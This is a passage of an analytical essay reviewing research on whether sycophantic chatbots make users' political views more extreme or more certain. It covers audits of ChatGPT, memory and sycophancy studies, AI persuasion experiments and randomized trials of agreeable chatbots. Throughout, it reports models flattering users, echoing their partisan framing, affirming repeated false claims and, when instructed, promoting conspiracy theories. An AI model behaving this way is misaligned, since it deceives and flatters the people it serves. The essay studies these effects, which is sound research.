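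In 7,674 political conversations, ChatGPT's score was on average 0.32 points higher for each one-point increase in the user's score. Controlling for the topic, the user's country and the version of ChatGPT hardly changed the result. When the team compared different conversations by the same user, the figure was 0.42, so ChatGPT's language varied with changes in that user's language, not just with differences among users.

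This is good evidence that ChatGPT picks up its users' vocabulary, but weaker evidence that it takes their side. Some of the paired terms, such as "voter fraud" and "voter suppression," refer to different things, and a chatbot can hardly explain that voter fraud is rare without using the phrase. But a chatbot that repeats "death tax" where "estate tax" would do accepts one side's description of the tax, and people may not notice.

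### What memory adds

Most audits begin with an empty conversation, but many chatbots now store information about their users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversations to test what difference this makes. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would and sent an average of 90 messages each. The team then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

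Each model answered without any context, with a student's past conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
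| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Knowledge of the user doesn't fully explain these increases. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the profile's contents. Some models also became more sycophantic when the team gave them long, unrelated conversations with no information about the user. This filler raised Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy by 15 points. The team couldn't test the commercial products' own memory systems, so it built a simple version, and the real ones may behave differently.

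The dilemmas were about personal conflicts. For politics, the team asked two of the models to explain a policy the government could adopt on each of ten issues, such as immigration and taxes. Each student then rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how closely the answers matched their own views. Only some of the answers drew on the student's past conversations.

Past conversations had no significant effect on either model's average rating, but with only 38 students, this result isn't very informative. For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimated effect was 0.18 points, and the P value implies an interval from about −0.3 to 0.65, so a fairly large increase remains possible.

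The models' answers were closer to a student's political views when the model had inferred those views accurately. The researchers had each model describe the student's views, and the student rated the description's accuracy. When the student rated it very accurate, answers were about 0.4 points closer to the student's views for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini than when the model declined to guess. Students found the descriptions at least somewhat accurate 45% of the time for Claude and 71% of the time for GPT.

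Past conversations therefore seem to personalize political answers mainly when they reveal the user's politics, and many don't. The study didn't test memory profiles on political questions. If a profile recorded that a user is conservative, the chatbot could begin every later conversation already knowing the kind of information that Bisbee and colleagues' simulated users took several messages to convey.

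### The argument that chatbots moderate their users

In a March 2026 Financial Times article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the data journalist John Burn-Murdoch reached a much more optimistic conclusion. He found that the leading chatbots steer people from the most extreme positions toward moderate ones closer to those of experts. Grok pulled conversations toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them toward the center-left. On average, the chatbots moderated committed partisans on both sides, even when they had information about the partisans' politics. They also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which fits Bisbee and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT did not change its position on vaccines.

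Burn-Murdoch also used simulated users. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, these users discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, with each chatbot several times. Half of the users had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans, and half had no political background. He matched users to chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer. The matching matters because conservatives who choose Grok and liberals who choose ChatGPT could sort themselves into different information environments without any personalization.

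In UnHerd (2026), the organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch criticized how Burn-Murdoch calculated the effect on users. He gave 80% weight to the simulated user's original position and 20% to the chatbot's. If u is the user's position and c is the chatbot's, the user's new position is

0.8u + 0.2c.

The formula therefore moves every user exactly a fifth of the way toward the chatbot. Burn-Murdoch justified the weights with a large study of persuasion, but Rosen-Birch points out that the chatbots in that study had been told to persuade people. Ordinary chatbots may well move people less. Some people might not move toward the chatbot at all. In Bail's Twitter experiment, Republicans became more conservative after following a liberal account.

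This criticism is right about the size of the effect and about whether real people would change their views. It matters less for the other half of the analysis, which compares the chatbots' positions with the users'. If the chatbots were more moderate than committed partisans, that is a useful finding about exposure, whatever weights Burn-Murdoch chose. Rosen-Birch also unfairly accuses him of completely ignoring sycophancy, when he checked whether the result held if the chatbots knew the user's leaning. A fairer complaint is that simulated users may not bring out sycophancy the way real people do, a weakness the analysis shares with Bisbee and colleagues' audit.

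### Leaning toward the user from closer to the center

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a chatbot can move toward every user and still be more moderate than most partisans. Suppose opinions run from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). A hypothetical chatbot takes a position of 45 by default and moves 40% of the way from there toward whoever it is talking to:

c = 45 + 0.4 × (u − 45).

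The last column of the table adds Burn-Murdoch's assumption that users move a fifth of the way toward the chatbot.

| User's position | Chatbot's position with that user | User's position afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 14.2 |
| 45 | 45 | 45.0 |
| 60 | 51 | 58.2 |
| 90 | 63 | 84.6 |

The chatbot's answers to the users at 10 and 90 are 32 points apart, so an auditor who compared them could reasonably accuse the chatbot of telling each side what it wants to hear. But each answer is closer to the center than the user who received it, and under the assumed weights, the gap between the two users shrinks from 80 points to 70.4.

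If the chatbot in this example had stayed at 45 with everyone, the gap would have shrunk to 64. By adapting to users, the sycophantic chatbot lost 40% of its moderating effect but still narrowed the gap.

Bisbee and colleagues' results suggest that real chatbots also agree with users only partway. ChatGPT still rejected the claim about illegal voting outright in 60–70% of its answers to extreme conservatives, which would be unlikely if it had fully adopted their views.

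The moderating effect would disappear if the chatbot took a more extreme position than its user. For example, a user at 60 might mention owning guns, and the chatbot might treat them as a typical conservative and answer from 70. If the user then moved a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's position, they would end up at 62. Chatbots do seem to stereotype people somewhat. ChatGPT recommended health-food and vegan restaurants to the progressive activist about three times as often as to any other persona, although the persona's instructions didn't mention diet. This problem could affect mild partisans more than extreme ones, because a chatbot has less room to take a position more extreme than one already near the end of the scale.

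To find out how often chatbots overshoot, researchers would need to place each user and each answer on the same scale, as Burn-Murdoch did, and report results separately for mild partisans. The published extract of his article gives averages for hardliners and for most people. Bisbee and colleagues recorded whether their simulated users thought they had won the argument, which doesn't measure how far the chatbot moved.

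## Deciding which findings carry over from feeds to one-to-one conversation

We can't infer how chatbots affect their users from how often they side with them. The feed experiments measured effects on attitudes, but reading a feed is quite unlike having a conversation. Whether the null results of 2020 apply to chatbots depends on what caused them. Some of the likely causes are also present with chatbots. But one possible cause, that political opinions are hard to change, looks weaker now because chatbots have changed people's opinions within minutes by arguing with them.

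### Comparing people, treatments, outcomes and settings

External validity is how well a result holds outside the study that produced it. Social scientists judge it by comparing the study with the case they care about in four respects: the people, the treatment (what the researchers changed), the outcome (what they measured) and the setting.

Differences in people are the easiest to handle. Suppose a change to a feed affects people who are interested in politics by 0.05 SD and everyone else by 0.01 SD. If 60% of the participants are interested in politics, the average effect is

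0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.034 SD.

If only 20% of another population is interested, the expected effect there is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.018 SD. This adjustment works only if the researchers measured every trait that changes the effect, and it doesn't correct for the other three differences.

The difference in treatment is a much bigger obstacle. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, whereas a sycophantic chatbot adds agreement with something the user has just written. Reweighting the Facebook data can't correct for this difference. People who worry about chatbots also often worry about certainty, which was not among the experiment's eight measures. And the experiment ran during a presidential campaign, when most chatbot conversations don't take place.

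Researchers can try to carry over either the size of an effect or only its direction. Carrying over the size requires a close match in all four respects, or good evidence that the mismatches don't matter, while a looser match is enough for the direction. For example, if hostile political content makes people colder toward their opponents on several platforms, in several countries and in different years, it will probably do the same in a chatbot conversation, even if nobody can say by how much.

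### Findings that expire

In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) argues that these comparisons can't account for the passage of time. Researchers can apply a result to a new place only if the people and circumstances there have some counterpart in the original study, but the future contains things that no past study could have included. His example is research on government censorship from before people had phones with cameras. Much of it stopped being a good guide once protesters in the Arab Spring could film events and share them. He thinks online behavior changes so quickly that academics may not be able to replace old findings as fast as they go out of date.

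Chatbots are an extreme case of this. Nobody in the 2020 experiments had used ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two years later.

*Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* applies the same argument to the Meta project. It calls the experiments beautiful but questions whether they taught anyone much about social media in general. Instagram, for example, began relying much more heavily on algorithmic recommendations in 2021, so the chronological-feed experiment already described a past version of the platform when it was published in 2023. Nobody can repeat the experiments, because the platforms have changed and Meta is unlikely to cooperate again. The paper also harshly criticizes the experiments' published caveats, paraphrasing one as "our results might have been different if we had run a different experiment".

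Munger (2024), in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, writes that the Meta2020 researchers struggled to turn theoretical concepts into changes they could make on a platform. Munger's example is "echo chamber", which one of the project's papers used for exposure to like-minded sources and another used for the way people's social connections select what they see. Munger concludes that governments should regulate platforms proactively instead of waiting for academics to work out what the platforms do.

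He is right that the numbers are out of date and the caveats are vague. But he also asks what people were saying before the experiments that they can't say now. In 2019, someone could have claimed that five weeks away from Facebook would lower the typical user's affective polarization by 0.2 SD. Allcott and colleagues' confidence interval ended at 0.062 SD, so that claim no longer holds up for people like their volunteers in a similar campaign. Someone who had expected an effect of 0.02 SD had no reason to change their mind.

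Munger also mocks researchers' attention to whether a result passes a significance threshold. His example is Allcott and colleagues' estimate that leaving Facebook reduced voting for Trump by 0.026 units on their measure, with an interval from −0.046 to −0.005. The estimate narrowly missed the preregistered threshold after adjustment. This is a good argument against treating such a result as zero, but not against the experiment, because readers can see the interval for themselves.

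Some of the findings have also lasted longer than he might have expected. When Gauthier and colleagues turned off X's algorithm in 2023, political attitudes stayed about the same, as they had in 2020 on Facebook and Instagram, which have a different owner.

In *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) give a more general reply: even a perfect experiment relies on assumptions, such as that treating one person doesn't affect another, so having to make assumptions about the future is no reason to give up. They also argue that findings often expire for reasons researchers can study. When health authorities published the death rates of surgery patients, hospitals had an incentive to treat healthier people, and the rates became a worse measure of quality. Similarly, people who post on social media adapt to whatever the ranking algorithm rewards.

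Jang and colleagues add that an explanation can remain useful after the numerical estimate attached to it no longer holds. They borrow an example from the economist Herbert Simon, who described the germ theory of disease as advice to look for a microorganism when you encounter a disease. The advice is often wrong, since many diseases have other causes, but it gives doctors a place to start.

Applying the Facebook results to chatbots means identifying what caused them and checking whether each cause is present in chatbot conversations, rather than reusing the estimates. Findings about one version of a chatbot will need the same check before they are applied to later versions, since chatbots change at least as fast as feeds. In one experiment on political persuasion, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, while the August 2024 version moved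 them by 8.6.

### Which causes of the Facebook results apply to chatbots

One likely reason attitudes barely moved in 2020 is that people saw little politics in their feeds. This reason applies to chatbots more clearly than the other likely ones do. About 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was political, compared with roughly 0.5% to 4% of chatbot conversations.

A conversation takes up more of a person's attention than a post. A typical Facebook user saw at most ten like-minded political posts a day. At five seconds each, that comes to about 15 minutes over two and a half weeks. At the higher estimate of political chatbot use, a person has one political conversation in that time, and if it lasts nine minutes, the two amounts are fairly similar. At the lower estimate, a person has one such conversation every 20 weeks, compared with nearly two hours of like-minded posts. Both comparisons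 probably make the chatbot's share look too large, because nine minutes is the average from an experiment that paid people to take part, and because most political conversations with chatbots are requests for information or help.

For now, other sources dilute a chatbot's influence as they do a feed's. People in the 2020 deactivation experiment reported getting political information from other media, friends and family about 26 times a week. At that rate, a person would get political information from those sources between 65 and 520 times for every political conversation with a chatbot. These numbers are probably lower outside an election season.

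This protection could weaken if people ask a chatbot about the news instead of reading it, because they would then see less of other sources. It could also weaken if they use the chatbot to interpret those sources. Ruth, the invented supporter of stricter gun laws, could paste in an opponent's article and ask what is wrong with it. On Facebook, a like-minded post only competes with that article for her attention. A sycophantic chatbot could give her a rebuttal every time she came across a good argument from the other side, so she would still read varied sources but be less influenced by them.

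The problem of long prior exposure carries over least well to chatbots. Most participants in the 2020 Facebook experiments had already used the platform for years, but someone who has just started talking to a chatbot about politics has no such history. Researchers can therefore still compare people who get a chatbot with people who don't. This will become harder as more people become long-time users, and experiments that take chatbots away would then have the same weakness as the Facebook ones.

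Many new chatbot users already know their own side's best arguments from years of newspapers, television and conversations with friends. Levy's experiment suggests that giving Facebook users more news from their own side had little effect on their feelings about the parties. A chatbot that repeated familiar arguments might have just as little effect.

The remaining explanation is that people are hard to persuade, and experiments with chatbots have undermined it more than the others. If people's political opinions hardly respond to anything they read, a chatbot's agreement should matter no more than a feed's.

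### How far chatbots can change people's minds

Psychologists thought conspiracy theories were among the hardest beliefs to change because they met needs that evidence couldn't. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers had just never heard a good enough rebuttal. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then had GPT-4 Turbo answer that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group discussed something unrelated.

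Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot claims they checked as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

The finding looks sound, although the published data contained errors. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that a mistake in merging code added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected record of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, covers 2,044 people and still shows a drop in belief of about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, the first author of the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper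 that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

Chatbots can also weaken partisan beliefs during a heated campaign. Before the 2024 US election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations in which a chatbot fact-checked those claims lowered people's confidence in them more than either an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was false. The strongest believers changed most, though they also had the most room to change. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes a more recent study in which chatbots also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that were still emerging.

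The largest experiments concern ordinary political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues drawn from a set of 707. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns but continued for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

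A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points. A 200-word persuasive message from the same model moved them by about 6.9, so the conversation was roughly 50% more effective than the message. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, or about 4 points out of 10.

If answers on this scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, a 10.5-point shift is 0.42 SD, and the 4 points left after a month are 0.16 SD. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out any effect larger than 0.12 SD from showing people fewer like-minded posts on Facebook for three months. The comparison is loose because the shift was in opinions on the issue under discussion, while the Facebook study used much broader measures of polarization. Still, it is hard to argue that the Facebook results were null because political opinions cannot change.

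Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made the models persuasive. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values worked less well than this basic instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

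Giving the model information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. In these experiments, personalization, which was Pariser's worry, mattered far less than how much information the model presented. This is some evidence against the view that personalization is what makes chatbots dangerous.

Persuasion is harder when the question is whom to vote for. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that more than 2,000 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely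 Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, the effects were about 10 points. When Lin and colleagues contacted people again more than a month later, roughly a third of the effect remained.

The gap between 3.9 and 10 points is some evidence that a bitter American campaign makes people harder to persuade, although three elections are too few to be sure. Even in that campaign, the chatbot's effect was about four times the average for political ads in 2016 and 2020. A typical ad lasts 30 seconds, so it would persuade more per minute than the chatbot, but people will talk to a chatbot for six minutes, at least when they are paid to.

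That condition matters for all these experiments. Participants were paid, gave the conversation their attention and answered the survey soon afterward. According to a Nature Asia (2025) summary of Lin and colleagues' work, participants also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. Knowing the chatbot's purpose could have made them more guarded or more willing to listen.

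### From arguing to agreeing

None of these experiments tested sycophancy. The chatbots argued for a position the researchers had chosen, often against what the person believed. A sycophantic chatbot argues for whatever the person already thinks, or simply approves of it. If users move part of the way toward a chatbot's position, as Burn-Murdoch assumed, a chatbot that takes exactly the user's position won't move them at all.

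An experiment on partisan chatbots provides a better clue, because some participants talked to a chatbot that shared their politics. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to versions of GPT-3.5 with a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, without telling them about the slant. In one task, participants asked about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Republicans who talked to the conservative chatbot became no more favorable to conservative topics than Republicans who talked to the neutral one. Democrats who talked to the liberal chatbot likewise became no more favorable to liberal topics than Democrats who talked to the neutral one.

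Fisher and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, meaning that people had little room to move further in that direction. On the conservative topics, Republicans already agreed strongly. On the liberal topics, even the neutral chatbot had moved members of both parties to the left, so the liberal one could add little. The experiment had about 50 people from each party per chatbot, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

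The second task had no such ceiling. People acted as a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, submitted a plan to the chatbot, and revised it after its feedback. This time, the liberal chatbot significantly changed Democrats' spending in all four areas compared with the neutral version, and the conservative chatbot did the same for Republicans. The changes generally followed the chatbot's slant.

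These chatbots had instructions to be partisan, so they could recommend going further than the user had. Such overshooting could make an agreeable chatbot polarizing, and the budget task suggests that people will follow such recommendations. The task doesn't show what happens when a chatbot only praises the user's plan.

A chatbot's approval might still make people more certain without changing their positions. The conspiracy experiments measured certainty by asking people how sure they were that a claim was true, and conversation lowered it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether conversation could also raise it. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue for it or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it.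 People also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it, and they trusted AI more afterwards.

The experiments used models whose instructions allowed them to lie. Telling a model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. So the result is more a warning about what conversation can do to undecided people than a description of everyday chatbots. It also leaves open whether agreement makes already convinced people more certain.

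Differences in training are another reason not to apply the persuasion results directly. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that predicted how far each possible reply would move a person's opinion, then had the chatbot choose the best of at least 12. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. Developers of commercial chatbots use similar methods, but usually to find replies that people approve of. Replies that flatter people are probably quite different from replies that change their minds.

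### How a conversation differs from a feed

A feed can only select from existing posts, while a chatbot writes an answer for the person who asked. This difference probably matters most for unusual opinions. Someone with a mainstream view can find many posts that agree with it, but someone with an odd theory about a local election may find none, and a sycophantic chatbot can write support for that theory. Personalization had only a small benefit in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that tailoring adds little for common political opinions.

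A chatbot can also reply to the user's own reasons, which probably strengthens its effect in whichever direction it argues. This may partly explain why conversation persuaded people more than a static message did, although the conversations were also longer and contained more information. When a chatbot disagrees, it can address the exact point a belief rests on, as in the conspiracy experiments. When it agrees, it can tell users that their reasoning is sound. That gives them no new reason to take a more extreme position, but it might well make them surer of the one they have.

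Chatbots should be less polarizing than groups because their users have no audience to perform for, unless they post the conversation. Group members also have to move toward the dominant position to win approval, whereas a sycophantic chatbot approves of its users whatever their position, so they gain nothing by becoming more extreme.

Chatbots probably also show people less of the kind of hostility that affected participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. Many of the posts that anger people on social media come from opponents behaving badly, whereas a chatbot usually discusses those opponents politely and in the abstract. Its effect on affective polarization should therefore be smaller than its effect on certainty, and a sympathetic account of the other side could improve people's feelings toward that side. This would change if chatbots joined in when users expressed contempt for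 their opponents.

Someone who posts a dubious claim on Facebook may be corrected by a friend or relative. In a private chat, only the chatbot can disagree. If it doesn't, the user may assume there are no objections to the claim. This makes users more likely to grow more certain of their views in a chat than on a feed.

Replacing many publishers with a few shared models could help or hurt. When people read many sources, independent errors tend to cancel. If nine outlets have independent slants of typical size s, their average has a typical slant of s/√9, or a third as much. Someone who relies on a single model doesn't get this benefit, though people who read several outlets also get less of it than the formula implies, because they choose outlets that lean the same way. But if many people use the same few models, they start from similar default answers, which could bring liberals and conservatives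 closer together. One bad update can also make a chatbot more sycophantic for everyone at once, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

Finally, chatbots mix agreement with factual information. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept repeating a false claim and seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, depending on the model. On most facts, then, even a persistent user will usually meet resistance. This resistance should limit how far a chatbot can push someone into error, and Fisher and colleagues found that plain information from a neutral chatbot can move members of both parties. But it offers less protection against a chatbot that states only the true facts that favor the user's side.

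Factual content can also make agreement more convincing, particularly if people regard the chatbot as impartial. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Penn State researchers found people trusted a chatbot more when its style was more conversational, even when its information was wrong. Many people have no firm idea of a chatbot's politics, whereas a reader of a partisan Facebook Page knows which side it is on and may discount its praise.

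DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether ChatGPT is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. They had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no warning. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who read the strongest warning, who also argued back more.

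Part of both declines might have happened without any conversation, since people who give a high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time. That tendency doesn't explain the difference between the groups, which suggests that chatbots benefit from a reputation for neutrality that politicians are now attacking. If people come to see chatbots as partisan, they may discount disagreement from a chatbot they associate with the other side while still welcoming its agreement, or switch to one they think shares their views. The persuasion experiments would then be out of date because of the kind of change Jang and colleagues describe, a change in behavior that researchers can observe and study.

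### Which findings transfer

In the table, "with conditions" means that the finding should hold for chatbots only if the stated condition does.

| Finding | Does it transfer to agreeable chatbots? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Politics is a small part of what the typical user sees | Yes | Chatbot logs show an even smaller share than on Facebook |
| Opinions, certainty and feelings toward the parties can change separately | Yes | This depends on how people hold opinions, not on the technology |
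| Experiments on individuals can miss effects on other people | Yes | Chatbot users also talk to friends and post online |
| Other sources dilute the effect of any one source | With conditions | People must keep using other sources and not rely on the chatbot to interpret them |
| Removing an influence may not reveal what it did | With conditions | This applies to long-time users; researchers can still give chatbots to people who haven't used them much |
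| Hostile content makes people colder toward the other party | With conditions | The chatbot must express or endorse hostility |
| More news from one's own side has little effect on feelings toward the parties | With conditions | The chatbot must act mainly as a news source; personal validation may work differently |
| A few minutes of conversation can move opinions by 4 to 10 points | With conditions | The chatbot must argue for a position different from the user's, for example by overshooting |
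| Changing a feed for three months barely moves political attitudes | No | The treatment was a reduction in like-minded posts, and nobody measured certainty |
| Ranking removes only about one percentage point of cross-cutting news | No | A chatbot writes its answers and doesn't rank posts from friends |
| People become more extreme to win a group's approval | No | A sycophantic chatbot approves of users without their having to move |

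## Testing the prediction directly: experiments with agreeable chatbots

Researchers have recently begun to test the prediction by randomly assigning people to chatbots that agree with them to different degrees. Chatbots instructed to agree made people's political opinions more extreme and more certain, while ordinary chatbots had no detectable effect on how extreme those opinions were. In a large experiment on economic and social decisions, an ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together even though it favored the user's side.

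### Conversations about gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how they worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, talked briefly with GPT-4o, then gave both ratings again. One group talked with a sycophantic version instructed to validate and affirm their views. A second had a disagreeable version that questioned their beliefs and introduced other perspectives, and a third had GPT-4o without special instructions. The control group talked with the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed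 abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, tested what caused these effects. Some of the sycophantic chatbots gave facts that supported the user's opinion, while others only validated it. The disagreeable chatbots either gave opposing facts or simply disagreed. One-sided facts were the main cause of the changes in extremity and certainty, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

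Praise seems to have done little to make people surer of what they already thought. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuade mostly by supplying information. It also means that a developer could remove every compliment from a chatbot's answers and still leave its users more extreme, if the chatbot kept choosing facts that favored their side.

The result for the unmodified chatbots matters most for predicting what happens outside the laboratory, since few people tell a chatbot to flatter them. As Iyer's summary reports, these chatbots did not significantly increase extremity. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, describe this as no effect of standard models, which is a little stronger than a null result justifies. If the groups were equal in size, about 525 people across the first two experiments talked to an unmodified chatbot about politics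 and about 525 talked about pets. A simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of

1.96 × √(1/525 + 1/525) ≈ 0.12 SD.

Because participants gave their opinions before the conversation, the real margin of error was probably smaller, perhaps 0.06 SD. Even an estimate of exactly zero would be consistent with an effect of that size. That would be small for one conversation, but it is twice the estimated effect that leaving Facebook for five weeks had on affective polarization. The data are good evidence that ordinary chatbots affect extremity much less than deliberately sycophantic ones could, and weaker evidence that they have no effect.

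### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann studied choices instead of political opinions. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, and how strongly to support a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. Most had real money at stake. The set came from an earlier project by other economists, so the team could not pick decisions likely to produce a particular result.

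After reading about each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, such as toward sending little or a lot. They were then randomly assigned to decide right away, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first. Conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes and opened with a message telling the chatbot which way the participant leaned, which the participant could edit. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one had an extra sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

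To measure sycophancy, the team listed 201 possible arguments and had another language model record which ones the chatbot raised. With the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the arguments favored the user's leaning and 38% opposed it. The chatbot also tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

The team defined polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. If a chatbot pushes everyone further in the direction they already leaned, the gap widens.

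| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that favored the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people who leaned in opposite directions | 1.03 SD | 0.81 SD | 1.00 SD |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. The two sides moved toward each other by similar amounts, 0.11 SD for people who leaned toward higher choices and 0.10 SD for those who leaned toward lower ones.

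The gap was about the same after a chat with the more sycophantic chatbot as it was without any chat. The estimated change was −0.03 SD, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.04. This rules out all but a very small polarizing effect on these decisions, even though the researchers had made the chatbot unusually agreeable.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the change was significant at the 10% level in ten of them. The gap widened at that level in only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. About three of the 30 tests would pass that threshold by chance alone, so the coffee result may well be due to chance. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and nonmoral decisions, or between decisions with a right answer and those that depended on taste. People who used AI at least weekly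 moved closer together than people who used it less.

Confusion alone probably doesn't explain why conversations narrowed the gap. It could have contributed, because when people choose more randomly, those near the ends of a scale have more room to move toward the middle than away from it. But where a decision had a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 SD, which confusion would not do. The content of the conversations must have mattered too, not just the extra time to think. People who didn't chat decided sooner, but the effect was no larger in tasks where people took longer, and it was smaller where the chatbot's arguments were more one-sided.

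The experiment also measured how certain people were that they had made the best decision. The ordinary chatbot raised this certainty by 0.14 SD for decisions with a correct answer and 0.12 SD for the others. But it did not make people significantly surer that the right choice lay on the side they had first favored. Many seem to have become more confident in a choice closer to the other side's.

The more sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty more but seems to have reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. So sycophancy can make people more confident without making them more extreme, as in the example of Ruth.

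### How a chatbot can favor one side and still narrow the gap

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who lean toward one side have mostly overlooked the arguments for the other, so the few opposing arguments a sycophantic chatbot raises may influence them more than the many supporting ones.

Suppose there are five good arguments on each side of a decision. Someone leaning toward yes has already thought of four arguments for yes and one for no. A chatbot then raises three arguments for yes and two for no, without knowing which ones are new to the user. On average, the number of new arguments is

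for yes: 3 × 1/5 = 0.6
for no: 2 × 4/5 = 1.6.

Most of what the user learned favored the other side, even though the chatbot mostly took the user's side. If the chatbot is more sycophantic and raises four arguments for yes and one for no, the user learns an average of 0.8 new arguments for each side and has no reason to change their view. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes every argument is equally convincing, but it reproduces the experiment's pattern with proportions close to the real ones.

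This explanation also implies that a chatbot becomes polarizing if it is one-sided enough. Across the tasks and both chatbots, each additional percentage point of supporting arguments went with choices about 0.011 SD further apart. Extending that line from 77% to a chatbot that gives only supporting arguments yields

−0.03 + 23 × 0.011 ≈ 0.22 SD,

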